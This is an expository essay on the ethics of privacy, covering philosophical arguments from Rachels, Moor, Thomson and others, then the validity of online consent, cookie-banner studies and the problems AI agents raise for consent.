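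Moor had two doubts about Rachels's argument. Not everyone wants varied relationships, and some who do may not need privacy to have them, because they don't care how others see them. Reiman (1976), in *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood*, thought that Rachels was wrong about what makes a relationship intimate. A patient may tell her psychoanalyst things she would never tell her husband without becoming closer to the analyst. Her marriage is intimate because she and her husband care for each other. These objections refute the claim that every close relationship rests on privacy. They do not refute the more modest claim that most people would find it hard to have friends and colleagues, and to treat friends as friends and colleagues as colleagues, if everyone could always watch. That is a good reason to think that other values depend on privacy, but it does not show that privacy is good in itself.

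Deborah Johnson proposed in her textbook *Computer Ethics* that privacy is an essential aspect of autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own choices. Autonomy, she wrote, is "inconceivable without privacy". Santa Clara University's *Why we care about privacy* quotes one argument for this. People run their lives partly by choosing whom to have relationships with and of what kind, and information shapes those relationships, so a person who can't control who has information about her loses a good deal of autonomy. If autonomy is good in itself and nobody can have it without privacy, then privacy is necessary for something good in itself, which Moor called "the next best thing" to being an intrinsic good.

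Moor answered Johnson with a story. Tom is skilled with electronics and likes to know everything about you. He secretly searches your financial, medical and criminal records, and learns about your late mortgage payments and a drink-driving charge that you thought everyone had forgotten. He hides cameras that record your every movement, and watches the recordings for entertainment. You know nothing about it, and Tom never harms you, tells anyone or uses what he learns. Moor concluded that you have "complete autonomy, just no privacy". One conceivable case like this is enough to refute the claim that autonomy is inconceivable without privacy.

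A defender of Johnson could deny that your autonomy is complete. You closed the curtains to decide who would see you, and Tom defeated that choice without your noticing. Similarly, a patient who agrees to one drug and unknowingly receives another feels that she has made her own choice, though she hasn't. This reply has some force, but it expands the meaning of autonomy to include deciding who sees you, which comes close to making privacy part of the definition. On the ordinary meaning, Tom's case is a counterexample to the claim that autonomy is impossible without privacy.

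Tom's case does not refute the claim that people without privacy usually have less autonomy, because it works only if he stays secret. Once you learn about the cameras, you will think before you dance in the kitchen or phone a divorce lawyer. The philosopher Matthew Liao describes a "personal agential realm" in which people work out their identity, values and aspirations, and a known observer could easily spoil it. So arguments from autonomy are strong against surveillance that people know about or suspect, but weak against surveillance that is perfectly secret.

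### Moor's core values

Moor then looked for a justification that did not depend on what particular people want. He called a value a core value if every human culture has it, and his list included life, happiness, freedom, knowledge, ability, resources and security. He argued that even the most barbaric culture has to find food and raise children to last, so its members must at least implicitly hold these values. He described this as an empirical claim, and he did not mean that every culture is moral or shares these goods fairly.

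Moor wished that privacy belonged on the list of basic values, since that would make it much easier to justify, but he thought it did not. Many couples presumably live together without giving each other any privacy, and do not miss it. He asked readers to imagine a family, and then a small tribe, with the same attitude, where everyone may know whatever they like about everyone else. The members might think that their society works better without secrets and that their relationships are richer for it, the reverse of what Rachels believed.

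Moor treated privacy as the *expression* of a core value, security. Every culture needs food and must pass on knowledge, but the food and the knowledge differ between cultures. Every culture also needs security, but a tribe whose members all know each other needs different protections than a large society of strangers does, since some of those strangers have hostile aims. When computers can also carry personal information quickly among those strangers, Moor thought it almost inevitable that people would express their need for security as a demand for privacy. He concluded that privacy is good as a means, because it supports all the core values, and is plausibly also good in itself in a crowded, computerised society.

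One attraction of this account is that it explains why ideas of privacy change. The US Constitution does not contain the word "privacy". Its Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, *Roe v. Wade* (overruled in 2022) protected them from government interference with the choice to have an abortion, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with records. Moor saw these as protections against new threats as they appeared.

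The argument depends on the imagined tribe, and anthropologists have studied real societies that resemble it. The Mehinaku of central Brazil, whom Gregor describes in *Mehinaku*, live in a village where the layout and houses let people see and hear almost everything. In response, they have become expert at managing impressions, advertising their good citizenship and going to great trouble to hide extramarital affairs and theft. In 1977 the psychologist Irwin Altman compared societies that seemed to have the most and the least privacy, and concluded that all of them regulate it, each by its own means. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Hancock (2022), in *How privacy's past may shape its future*, reached a similar view from research in history, anthropology and ethnography. Véliz finds practices that protect privacy in almost all societies, and traces the desire for it to traits that people share with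 some other animals, such as the need to withdraw and discomfort at being stared at.

So if a core value is simply one that appears in every culture, Moor was probably wrong to drop privacy from the list. He called his claim empirical, but he tested privacy against it by imagination. He has a better case if core values are those a society needs to survive, which was his reason for drawing up the list, since the Mehinaku have lived with very little privacy. All these societies seem to manage who sees and hears what. Control over records can't be universal in the same way, because many societies kept no records. A weaker version of Moor's main point therefore holds. People everywhere want some privacy, but how much they need, and of what kind, depends on the size of their society and on its tools.

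The argument's other weak point is its appeal to security. According to Moor, Tom's spying is wrong in itself because it violates your security, even though it does you no other harm. If security means safety from harm, however, Tom has not violated it, because Moor's example rules out any such harm. If it means safety from being spied on, it is another name for privacy and explains nothing. More promisingly, security could mean having some protection besides other people's goodwill. You lack that protection, because Tom could publish the recordings tomorrow and you depend entirely on his not wanting to.

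### Power that nobody uses

Political theorists in the republican tradition, a school of thought about self-government unrelated to the American party, have developed this idea most fully. Its leading modern proponent, Philip Pettit, holds that a person is free when nobody dominates her, meaning that nobody can interfere with her choices at will. The standard example is the slave of a kind master who never gives an unwelcome order. This slave would be free if freedom were only the absence of interference, but on Pettit's view the slave is unfree because the master could start interfering at any time.

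The legal scholar Andrew Roberts applied the theory to privacy, first in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015) and then more fully in *Privacy in the Republic* (2019). He distinguished three situations. In one, someone uses what they learn about you to interfere in your life. For example, large British construction companies kept a secret database of 3,200 workers they regarded as troublemakers, apparently with information from the police, and people listed in it were denied jobs as a result. Any theory that values freedom can explain why this was wrong.

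In another situation, you know that somebody has read your internet history, though they have done nothing with it. Beate Roessler's account of privacy covers this. She holds that people understand themselves as autonomous partly through controlling how they present themselves, and that someone who knows she has been exposed begins to see herself through other people's eyes and adjusts her behaviour. The last situation is the hard one, because you never find out and nobody interferes. Your behaviour does not change, so your autonomy in Roessler's sense is unaffected. Roberts answers that whoever read your history now has a power over you that you don't control, and that this reduces your freedom whether or not you know. Tom has this kind of power over you.

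David Archard objected to giving mere knowledge so much weight. He wrote that someone who can't act independently just because others know her secrets has "a weak personality" and is held back by her own nature. Roberts replied with evidence that the reaction is normal. Survey respondents for the Younger Committee, a British government inquiry that reported in 1972, ranked privacy first among seven social and civil rights issues. In a later study by the sociologist Christena Nippert-Eng, participants considered the damage violations did to their sense of self far more serious than the practical consequences. This answers Archard well, but it doesn't help with Tom, since a person who never learns of a violation feels nothing. In that case the republican argument has to rest on the fact of dependence alone.

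The republican account of privacy also has to avoid treating every power to harm as domination. A strong neighbour could break your arm, and a friend could repeat what you told her, but few people would say that either one dominates you. The republican reply is that power counts as domination only when the person subject to it has no control over its use. The threat of prison restrains the strong neighbour. By the same reasoning, a hospital that holds your records under enforceable rules, with outsiders checking what its staff do, has less arbitrary power than a company that answers to nobody, even if the hospital knows more. On this view, holding data is wrong when the holder is unaccountable. Lack of accountability was also the main complaint of the 1973 US government committee on record-keeping.

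Roberts goes further, arguing that citizens can secure their privacy only by helping to make the rules that govern it, and that they need privacy to do so effectively. Véliz calls imposing surveillance on someone "an act of domination". In her earlier book *Privacy Is Power*, as The Philosopher summarises it, she argues that giving our data to companies would let the wealthy rule, and giving them to governments would lead to some form of authoritarianism. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that the power of surveillance has outgrown the institutions on which republicans traditionally relied to check it, and that citizens need stronger privacy and a dedicated counter-power.

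Of the arguments that other values depend on privacy, this one best fits databases, where somebody stores information about millions of people and looks at almost none of it. It justifies protecting data in proportion to the power they give, so it provides little reason to protect a pizza shop's record of someone's favourite topping.

### Four reasons to protect data

Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher of technology, thought that the search for a single essence or purpose of privacy delayed practical work. We can decide who may go near babies, nuclear reactors or bird sanctuaries, and why, without a theory of their essence. Van den Hoven (2009), in *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, therefore asked directly what moral reasons there are for restricting access to data about people, and gave four.

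The most obvious is harm. Criminals use personal data to steal identities and empty bank accounts, and stalkers use them to find victims. His gravest example is the Dutch population register, which was so well organised that it helped the Nazi occupiers to find and deport Jews. He thought it strange to say that the Nazis violated the privacy of the people they deported, and better to say that they used badly protected data to commit murder.

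A further reason is inequality in the market for data. Someone who buys coffee also hands over information about the purchase, but she seldom knows what it is worth or what she has agreed to, and can't bargain on fair terms. Van den Hoven's reason based on justice is less familiar. He took from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that different goods belong to different spheres of life and should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to those who need it and political office to those who win elections, and money should buy neither. Van den Hoven argued that information also has spheres, and that people object when it crosses between them even if they benefit. For example, few library users would want a librarian to recommend low-fat recipes after reading about their cholesterol in a medical file.

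Van den Hoven's last reason is moral autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives and present themselves without pressure to match others' picture of them. A file describes a person as she was, or as a member of a category, but she sees herself as unfinished and able to improve. He added that no file, however detailed, lets anyone know a person as she knows herself, so respecting her includes being modest about claims to know who she is.

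The list is useful because each reason calls for a different remedy. Locks and access limits reduce harm, but they do not help a customer who signs an unfair contract, and fair contracts do not keep medical data away from employers. Van den Hoven also claimed that liberals, who put individual rights first, and communitarians, who stress what people owe their communities, can agree on data protection because both oppose harm, exploitation and discrimination. They can agree for those three reasons while still disputing the liberal idea of the self behind moral autonomy.

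That last reason may still explain the case of Tom. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner (2008) imagined a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw nude photographs that someone had secretly taken of her, and that the photographs no longer exist. The invasion had no practical effect on her, but Posner counted her distress as a harm. Suppose instead that she never learns of it. Then she feels no distress, and once the photographs are gone the stranger has hardly any power over her. Most people will still think that the photographer wronged her, because she should have decided who saw her naked. If they are right, privacy has some value that doesn't depend on security, power or feelings. An intuition about an unusual case is weak evidence that privacy is a basic value, though Moor shared the intuition and said that he regarded privacy as good in itself.

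### Is there a right to privacy at all?

Thomson thought that even such cases needed no separate right to privacy. Thomson (1975) began *The Right to Privacy* by remarking that nobody seems to have a clear idea what the right is. The old formula, the right "to be let alone", misses some invasions of privacy and covers acts that are not invasions of privacy. Police who watch Smith through his walls with an X-ray device invade his privacy, but can truthfully say that they never went near him. Someone who hits Jones on the head with a brick has not let him alone, but has not invaded his privacy.

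She then proposed what she called a simplifying hypothesis, that every right people group under privacy is already part of some other right, mainly rights over one's property and one's own person. If you lock a picture in a safe and I look at it with an X-ray device, I violate your ownership of the picture, which includes a right to stop others from looking at it. If I torture you to learn a secret, I violate your right over your person. If I repeat what I promised to keep secret, I break a promise. On this view, you have a right to privacy because you have these other rights, and privacy explains none of them. A defender would say that the secretly photographed woman had a right over her body that already covered the photographs. Marmor (2015), in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, notes that disagreement about which cases belong under privacy made it hard to say what interest the right protects,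 leading some philosophers to doubt there was one.

Scanlon replied in the same issue that people's interest in privacy does not depend on ownership. A hotel guest has the same complaint against someone who spies through the wall as a person at home, although the hotel owns the walls. As Pomona College's teaching notes explain his view, societies set up conventional zones in which people can act without constantly watching for observers. Societies may draw these zones differently, but the zones matter because people have an interest in acting this way, whoever owns the room. Reiman reversed Thomson's order of explanation. In his view, rights over one's body and property presuppose a person who regards her life as her own, and a society teaches her to do so through customs of privacy.

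Computers raise a more direct difficulty for Thomson. Her account works best when someone obtains information by a wrongful act, such as breaking in or using the X-ray device. Michael Green's *Thomson on privacy*, from Pomona College, summarizes her view of facts that someone obtained innocently. She granted that publishing them might violate a right not to be caused distress, but thought that the public interest in a free press mostly outweighs that right. She denied that people have any right against gossip, and admitted that such a right would be a problem for her hypothesis.

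Most of the problems in computer ethics are of this kind. The city of Chicago had lawfully obtained its payroll and drug treatment records, and in Mason's story the harm came from matching them. Nobody broke into anything, and the employees did not own the files. Thomson could say that the clinic had promised confidentiality, but there are many records about which no one promised anything. She must then say either that matching them wrongs nobody, or that it is wrong for some reason other than violating rights. Her view is consistent, but it does little to explain the cases that people most want explained. It also remains a minority position. According to *The right to privacy unveiled*, the vast majority of philosophers and legal theorists who have considered the matter accept that there is a moral right to privacy, although they disagree about its nature.

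Reducing all our privacy rights to rights of property and person would not make privacy unimportant, because privacy rights would be as strong as the rights they reduce to. Thomson's argument counts against the claim that privacy is valuable in itself, but leaves open how much other things depend on privacy.

### Critics who think that privacy does harm

Richard Posner, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, took a more hostile view in the late 1970s. He used economics to argue that people often want privacy to hide discreditable facts from others who are deciding whether to deal with them. In his view, a job applicant who conceals a record of dishonesty resembles a shopkeeper who conceals a fault in the goods, and the law should not help either of them. He was more favourable to protecting private conversation, because people who fear eavesdroppers speak guardedly and communicate worse.

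Posner was right about some cases, such as a lender's fair claim to know about unpaid debts. But his argument assumes that more information leads to better decisions, and an employer may use a true fact badly. Moor gives the example of an employer who is reluctant to hire a man after he tests positive for HIV, although the result has little bearing on how well he would do the job. Posner's concern about one-sided knowledge also applies to the organisations that collect data. If it is unfair for an applicant to know more than an employer about what the applicant is selling, it is hard to see why a shop may know far more than its customers about what their data are worth.

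Feminist critics raised a more serious problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on privacy, Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1989 that men can use privacy to silence women and cover up abuse. If the law treats the home as private, it protects a violent husband from scrutiny along with everyone else.

This objection defeats any theory that gives privacy to households or tells the police to stay out of family life. It does less damage to informational privacy, which belongs to each person. A wife has privacy against her husband as well as against the state, and a husband who reads her messages and tracks her phone violates it. If she leaves him, her life may depend on his not learning her new address. Giving the right to individuals does not remove the conflict altogether, since the husband will also claim that what happened at home is his own information. Other people's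 safety outweighs his claim, so the objection shows that privacy can't have automatic priority.

Communitarians make the same point about the whole of society. Amitai Etzioni wrote that "giving up some measure of privacy is exactly what the common good requires". In a large, mobile society, anonymity makes it easier to commit fraud, evade taxes and use public services without paying for them. In *Rethinking Privacy*, William Simon objects partly to the tone of privacy's defenders. He thinks they often express a distrust of the state that is inconsistent with the regulation and welfare programmes many of them favour, and that they exalt extreme individual control over information "at the expense of sharing and sociability".

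Both make a fair criticism of the idea of privacy as a wall around an individual, but privacy can also be part of the common good. The secret ballot protects each voter from her employer or landlord, which also protects the election for everyone. Malloggi (2017) suggests that citizens without privacy may lose the capacity for civil disobedience, which a society may need from people it currently dislikes. Roberts grants that republicans traditionally suspected people of using privacy to escape their civic duties. He answers that self-government needs citizens who can form views and organise without anyone having power over them. These arguments don't determine how much a tax office may know about people, but they do mean that it can't settle the question by weighing one person's wish for secrecy against the good of everyone else.

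### When should privacy give way?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* calls informational privacy a "non-absolute" right, and none of the arguments for privacy supports a stronger one. The arguments leave open how strong a reason must be to override the right. Moor's principles of publicity, justified exceptions and adjustment are a method for deciding this, and his genetic test example shows how they work together.

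A healthy woman with a family history of breast cancer tests positive for a gene linked to it. If the hospital puts the result in her ordinary computerised record, her insurer and health workers throughout the state may be able to read it. The result may count against her when she applies for life insurance, and eventually against her children, who have no symptoms and have never been tested. Moor distinguished this *predictive* test, which looks for signs of future disease, from a *diagnostic* one, which confirms a disease doctors already suspect. The hospital could keep predictive results in a separate computerised record that fewer people can open. The principle of publicity requires it to tell the patient which record will hold her result. She may prefer the ordinary one, because her doctors would then know to look for early signs of cancer.

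Moor considers an exception when later research shows that a patient who took such a test must have passed on a treatable disease. Under his rule, an impartial person has to compare the harm of telling her adult children with the harm of staying silent. Telling them reveals something about their mother and breaks an agreement, but silence may endanger their health or their lives, so Moor favoured telling them.

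Small changes to the facts alter the answer. If no treatment existed, a warning would prevent much less harm, although it might help the children to plan. If each child had only an even chance of inheriting the gene, as with the best-known breast cancer genes, it would be debatable whether disclosure had the "great likelihood" of preventing far more harm than it would cause that Moor's rule requires, and the hospital would have a stronger reason to urge the mother to tell them herself. If an insurer asked for the result to avoid a loss, an impartial person would have to imagine every insurer being allowed to ask, and many people at risk would then refuse the test. Under the rule, an impartial person must also be willing to permit the breach "in morally similar situations", so the hospital has to count the effects of a general practice and not only those of one disclosure.

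Once the hospital has published the exception, future patients can decide whether to have the test knowing that the hospital may warn their children. The first patient did not have that choice, and Moor's rules do not fully make up for that. He accepted that breaches undermine confidence in a policy, which is one of the harms to be weighed.

Moor's method gives privacy extra weight, since a slightly better outcome doesn't justify a breach, but it doesn't make privacy supreme. It suits a case with one patient and one disease, where both harms are fairly clear. It is harder to apply to a government that wants to keep everyone's telephone records, because the benefit is a crime prevented and the harms are small or distant ones to millions of people. Véliz argues that such harms are hard to notice and measure, and calls the resulting belief that surveillance has no significant moral downside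 the "surveillance delusion". She recommends asking whether the surveillance undermines what it is supposed to protect, such as security or democracy, before trying to add up amounts of each. The Dutch population register would have passed most comparisons of harm before the war, when only Dutch officials used it.

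## When does agreeing to a privacy notice count as consent?

Consent changes what other people may do. For example, a patient's consent makes surgery treatment rather than assault. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this "moral magic", and Solove notes in *Murky Consent* (2024) that nearly all privacy laws rely on it to make data collection legitimate. If privacy is control over one's information, consent is also the main way to exercise that control. Online, consent usually means clicking "I agree" beside a link to a privacy notice that the person has not opened. Whether that click has any moral effect depends on what consent requires.

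### The conditions of consent

The requirements for consent come largely from medicine. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces their history from ancient Greek advice that doctors should "conceal most things from the patient" to the Nuremberg Code, a response to the medical atrocities of the Second World War, and then to modern bioethics. Bioethicists hold that a patient must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. Data protection law adds that consent must be for a specific purpose and that the person can withdraw it later.

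Consent must be free, informed and specific because it is a decision a person makes about her own affairs. Suppose a running app asks for a woman's location. If her employer makes all its staff install the app, the employer has made the choice, so her agreement is not free. If she agrees because she wants a map of her route, and does not know that the company sells the data to insurers, she has not consented to the sale. And if she agrees to "any use that improves our services", she has left the company to decide later how to use her data.

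The right to withdraw consent is harder to derive from autonomy, because autonomous people also bind themselves by signing leases and making promises, and respecting their autonomy could mean holding them to what they signed. But a landlord plans around a tenant's rent, while a company seldom depends on any one person's data. The company can also keep finding uses for the data long after the person's reasons for sharing it have gone. Letting her withdraw burdens the company little and returns the decision to her, though it does not make the earlier uses wrong.

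Being informed does not require reading everything. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing the anatomy, as long as she knows the risks that would matter to her. Similarly, an unread notice might support valid consent if nothing in it would surprise the user. *ACM Code of Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM by the drafters of the ACM's 2018 code, explains that disclosure in a long and practically unintelligible policy was not enough. The drafters wanted a "proactive agreement" with the user about the type, content and use of the data.

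### Opting in and opting out

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, writes most of these conditions into law. Consent requires "a clear affirmative act" that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A company that uses data for several purposes must get consent for each, and the person may withdraw it at any time. The company must also be able to prove that the person consented. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this mainly means proving that the person performed the act, not that they understood the terms.

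Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. An employer can therefore process bank details to pay wages without asking for consent, which is sensible because an employee could hardly refuse. AI companies often cite legitimate interests when they train models, which raises separate problems. Cookie banners exist because a different European rule requires consent before a website stores tracking files on a visitor's device.

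The usual American approach is notice and choice. An organisation posts a notice of its practices, and the law treats people as having consented if they keep using the service or don't opt out. The approach grew out of the fair information practices but is weaker. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, chose to let industry regulate itself. In 1998 it reported that 92% of American commercial websites collected data but only 14% gave notice of what they did. It encouraged the rest to publish policies voluntarily, then held companies to whatever they had published. A company could therefore avoid trouble by promising little. There are exceptions, such as the federal law that protects children's data online, and California now lets people opt out of the sale of their data.

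The difference matters in practice when someone does nothing. *Senseful Consense* (2026) reviews one measurement of a cookie banner in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. Under the European rule, about a quarter of these visitors consented. If the site had treated silence as agreement, more than 93% would have counted as consenting.

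### What people read and understand

Defenders of notice and choice can say that people who don't read privacy policies have decided it isn't worth the trouble. In the best-known study of the subject, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long reading them would take. The median policy among 75 of the most popular websites was 2,514 words long, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From audience figures, they estimated that an average American visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, with a range of 181 to 304 hours a year.

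The figure is old and rough. McDonald and Cranor used a list of sites from 2005 and extrapolated yearly visits from monthly counts. People may also need less time if they care about only a few risks or if one policy covers many sites. The lower estimate, for people who only skim for an answer, is 154 hours a year, still far more than almost anyone would spend.

More recent figures suggest that reading these documents has not become easier. *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2024) assessed 70 digital services. The privacy policy and terms of service together took an hour or more to read for 57 of them, and two hours or more for 34. The documents of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, ran to 123,049 words. Because Obar counted terms of service as well as privacy policies, the results can't show how much privacy policies have grown since 2008.

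To see whether people read what they agree to, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016) and asked 543 undergraduates to sign up, supposedly to evaluate it before launch. The sign-up page let them agree to the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service, which everyone was shown, provided for sharing data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and for handing over a first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

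Two other results make it less likely that the students skipped the policy because people in a survey are unusually careless, especially about a site they expect to use once. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who tend to report more concern about privacy. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) reports that 77.6% skipped the policy and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". It also cites Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who tracked more than 48,000 real visitors to software sellers in 2007 and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. The 2007 data is old, but nothing about online sign-up since then gives people more reason to read.

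Perhaps the fault lies in the documents. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 293 parents of children aged three to eight, who had to decide whether their child could use a learning website. The researchers randomly assigned each parent one of six versions of the privacy policy, then gave a six-question quiz on its main points. Passing required five correct answers. Among parents who saw plain text, 17.4% passed, and their median reading time was ten seconds. Highlighting the key sentences barely helped. A slideshow that held each slide on screen for at least five seconds raised the pass rate to 41.7%, but highlighted pages with simple explanations and the same enforced pauses had the lowest rate, 14.5%.

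With about 50 parents in each group, these comparisons are uncertain. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers report a reliable difference only between the slideshow and that worst format. The parents' low overall understanding is a firmer result, as is their willingness to agree anyway. In the groups that could consent regardless of their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed consented. Most parents in every group also reported that they had read and understood the policy.

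Cookie banners are short, but their design affects whether people accept. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues report a field study on a German website in which highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance substantially raised acceptance. Visitors they surveyed believed that the site collected nothing until they made a choice. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the banners on 680 popular British sites and judged that only 11.8% met minimal requirements drawn from European law. They then showed different banners to 40 people as they browsed, and found that moving the "reject" button off the first screen increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

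These studies are several years old, and the newer evidence is more about how common such designs are than how they work. *Senseful Consense* cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites, which found that 86% of the banners with a "reject" option used visual cues to steer visitors towards accepting. *The Clickwrap as Platform Governance* (Obar and Magalashvili, 2024) examined 50 sign-up screens, all of which put the "accept" prompt on a colourful button.

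Design may matter less than habit, however. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025, first released in 2021) tested consent requests on eight mock news sites, with and without tricks such as a preselected "Agree". Most participants agreed to every request, with or without the tricks. When the researchers preselected refusal or made agreeing harder, people moved towards refusing. If someone's answer depends on which button is easier to press, we learn little from it about what she wants done with her data, whether she agrees or refuses.

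### Decisions that no one can make alone

In 2013 Solove used the term "privacy self-management" for the approach of giving people rights to notice, access and consent and relying on them to protect themselves. He argued that it would fail even for a patient expert, because too many organisations hold data about each person for her to deal with them one by one. Better notices and fairer buttons would not solve this problem.

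Harm also often comes from combining data. Mason's argument about joined files was about permission, while Solove's is about people's ability to judge what they are agreeing to. When a woman lets a pharmacy record her purchases, or a fitness app record that she has stopped running, the information she would need to judge that decision does not exist yet, because it depends on what other companies later collect and who buys the data. The benefit of agreeing is immediate, while any harm is distant and uncertain.

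A user's answer to one consent request may also affect their answers to later ones. PYMNTS's *Contextual Consent* (2026) describes this effect in platform data and a randomised field experiment. The law judges each prompt separately, so it would not account for this effect.

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum made a more radical objection in 2014. Suppose 5,000 customers of a supermarket agree to tell it whether they have diabetes. The supermarket compares their shopping with everyone else's and learns which purchases tend to go with the disease. It can then estimate the chance that any other customer has diabetes. Even if the 5,000 gave perfect consent, refusing to answer doesn't protect the others from this inference. Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people volunteer reveals the same things about the many.

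This undermines the assumption that a decision to share data mainly concerns the person who makes it. Bougiakiotis (2026), in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, rejects that assumption, along with the idea that consent is good for privacy. Some data are also about several people from the start. A photograph of a party shows all the guests, and a message has a sender and a recipient. Grimmelmann (2009), in *Saving Facebook*, pointed out that users of social networks harm one another's privacy, and that the sharing that attracts them to the site also gives them the opportunity to do so.

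A defender of consent could accept the supermarket case but deny that it is a failure of consent. Researchers often learn about diabetes from volunteers, and nobody thinks that every other diabetic can veto the research. That seems right about learning the general pattern. But applying the pattern to a particular customer is a further step, which the volunteers' consent can't justify and which could still require her own.

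### What AI adds

AI makes consent harder to give, because a person can consent to a specific use only if somebody can state that use. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who agrees that her recordings may train a system for narrating audiobooks. The same model might later produce her voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. A longer notice would not help, because the company does not know what other people will ask the model to produce. Her consent would mean something if the company promised to allow only audiobooks and kept control of the model.

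Withdrawing consent is also difficult. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but this does not remove the record's influence on a model already trained on it. Removing that influence may mean retraining the model without the person's data, which is far too expensive to do for every request. So even a well-informed person who agrees to training may not be able to reverse that decision.

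People also tell AI systems a great deal about others. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reply to a colleague's email may paste in the whole message, including the colleague's remarks about his divorce. The user has agreed to the service's terms, but her colleague may not know that she uses it. An agent with access to her inbox can read messages from everyone who has written to her. Agents can also pass data on. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant sends her name and dates to a travel company's agent, which sends them to a hotel's agent. The user usually knows only about the assistant she spoke to.

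AI agents can also accept privacy notices for their users. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can book a flight without supervision, and an agent doing so on the web is likely to meet the same banners and notices as a human customer. If it clicks "accept", the site records an affirmative act, but the user may not know that the site exists. A human assistant can sign a contract that binds her employer because the employer has settled what she may agree to. Similarly, an agent told to refuse all optional tracking carries out its user's decision, probably more reliably than a tired person would. But an instruction to book a flight contains no decision about tracking. The agent could read 123,000 words of terms in moments, but someone still has to decide whether the terms are acceptable.

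Kochar and colleagues therefore propose that an agent should never state a privacy preference its user has not expressed. They think it should ask her, and decline if she is not there to answer. A general permission to act for someone raises the same problem on a larger scale, because companies can treat it as agreement to whatever the agent later does.

### Preference signals

One possible fix is to let people decide once and have software apply their decision on every site. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a 2002 web standard, let sites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could compare with their users' preferences. Do Not Track later sent sites a request not to track the user. According to Kochar and colleagues, both failed because nothing obliged companies to respect them.

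Their successor, Global Privacy Control, is backed by law. A browser attaches the signal to every request it sends, and California treats it as an opt-out from the sale and sharing of personal data. Browsers must offer it there from 2027, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have enforced it, sometimes in court. Kochar and colleagues say compliance is improving slowly. But Woollaston (2026) reports in *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* that Privado, which sells privacy compliance software, found that 87% of the large American sites it checked ignored opt-out signals, and that 56% in Europe kept tracking people who had rejected cookies. Privado profits from such findings, but even half these rates would mean that many people's choices have no effect. In Europe, a proposed Article 88b of the GDPR would require websites to respect machine-readable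 choices once standards exist. ProjectVRM, which campaigns for such tools, argues that a standard published in January 2026 by the engineering body IEEE already meets the need.

The proposal by Kochar and colleagues extends these signals to agents, covering whether an agent may be present on a person's device, what it may collect, what it may do with the data afterwards, whether it may stay after finishing a task, and which decisions it may make alone. By default, an agent could use data only for the task its user requested, and any other use, including advertising and model training, would need the user's explicit agreement. When the researchers examined the documents of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026, they found that current practice falls well short of this. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data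 for advertising, and 6 of 30 let users refuse review of their data by human staff. Companies stated what a setting did by default in only 40% of cases.

The researchers also built eight prototypes to test whether the signals could work. In one, a patient asks an assistant about her blood pressure. Unless she has set a preference, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training data set and a drug advertiser. She gets the same answer either way. In another, an agent researches a phone on eight publishers' sites. The publishers that respect the signal stop keeping logs, but the AI provider's own log hardly changes. When an agent runs on a company's computers, the user also cannot check whether the company obeyed the signal.

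Signals reduce the number of decisions, so they are a good answer to Solove's worry about scale. They don't help with Barocas and Nissenbaum's problem, because a person who sends the signal everywhere is still exposed by what others share. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, suggest giving such decisions to assemblies of citizens, who would deliberate and then consent or refuse on behalf of a group. This reflects that data concern many people at once. But a member who disagrees with the assembly has not consented, so the result is closer to democratic regulation than to consent.

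### Duties and limits

Another approach regulates what companies do with data after people have clicked "agree". The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, under which a company that holds people's data must handle those data in their best interests. Doctors and lawyers have duties of this kind because their patients and clients have to trust them with more than they can check. Under this duty, the running app could not sell its users' routes to insurers to use against them, even if its policy mentioned the sale and every user had agreed to it.

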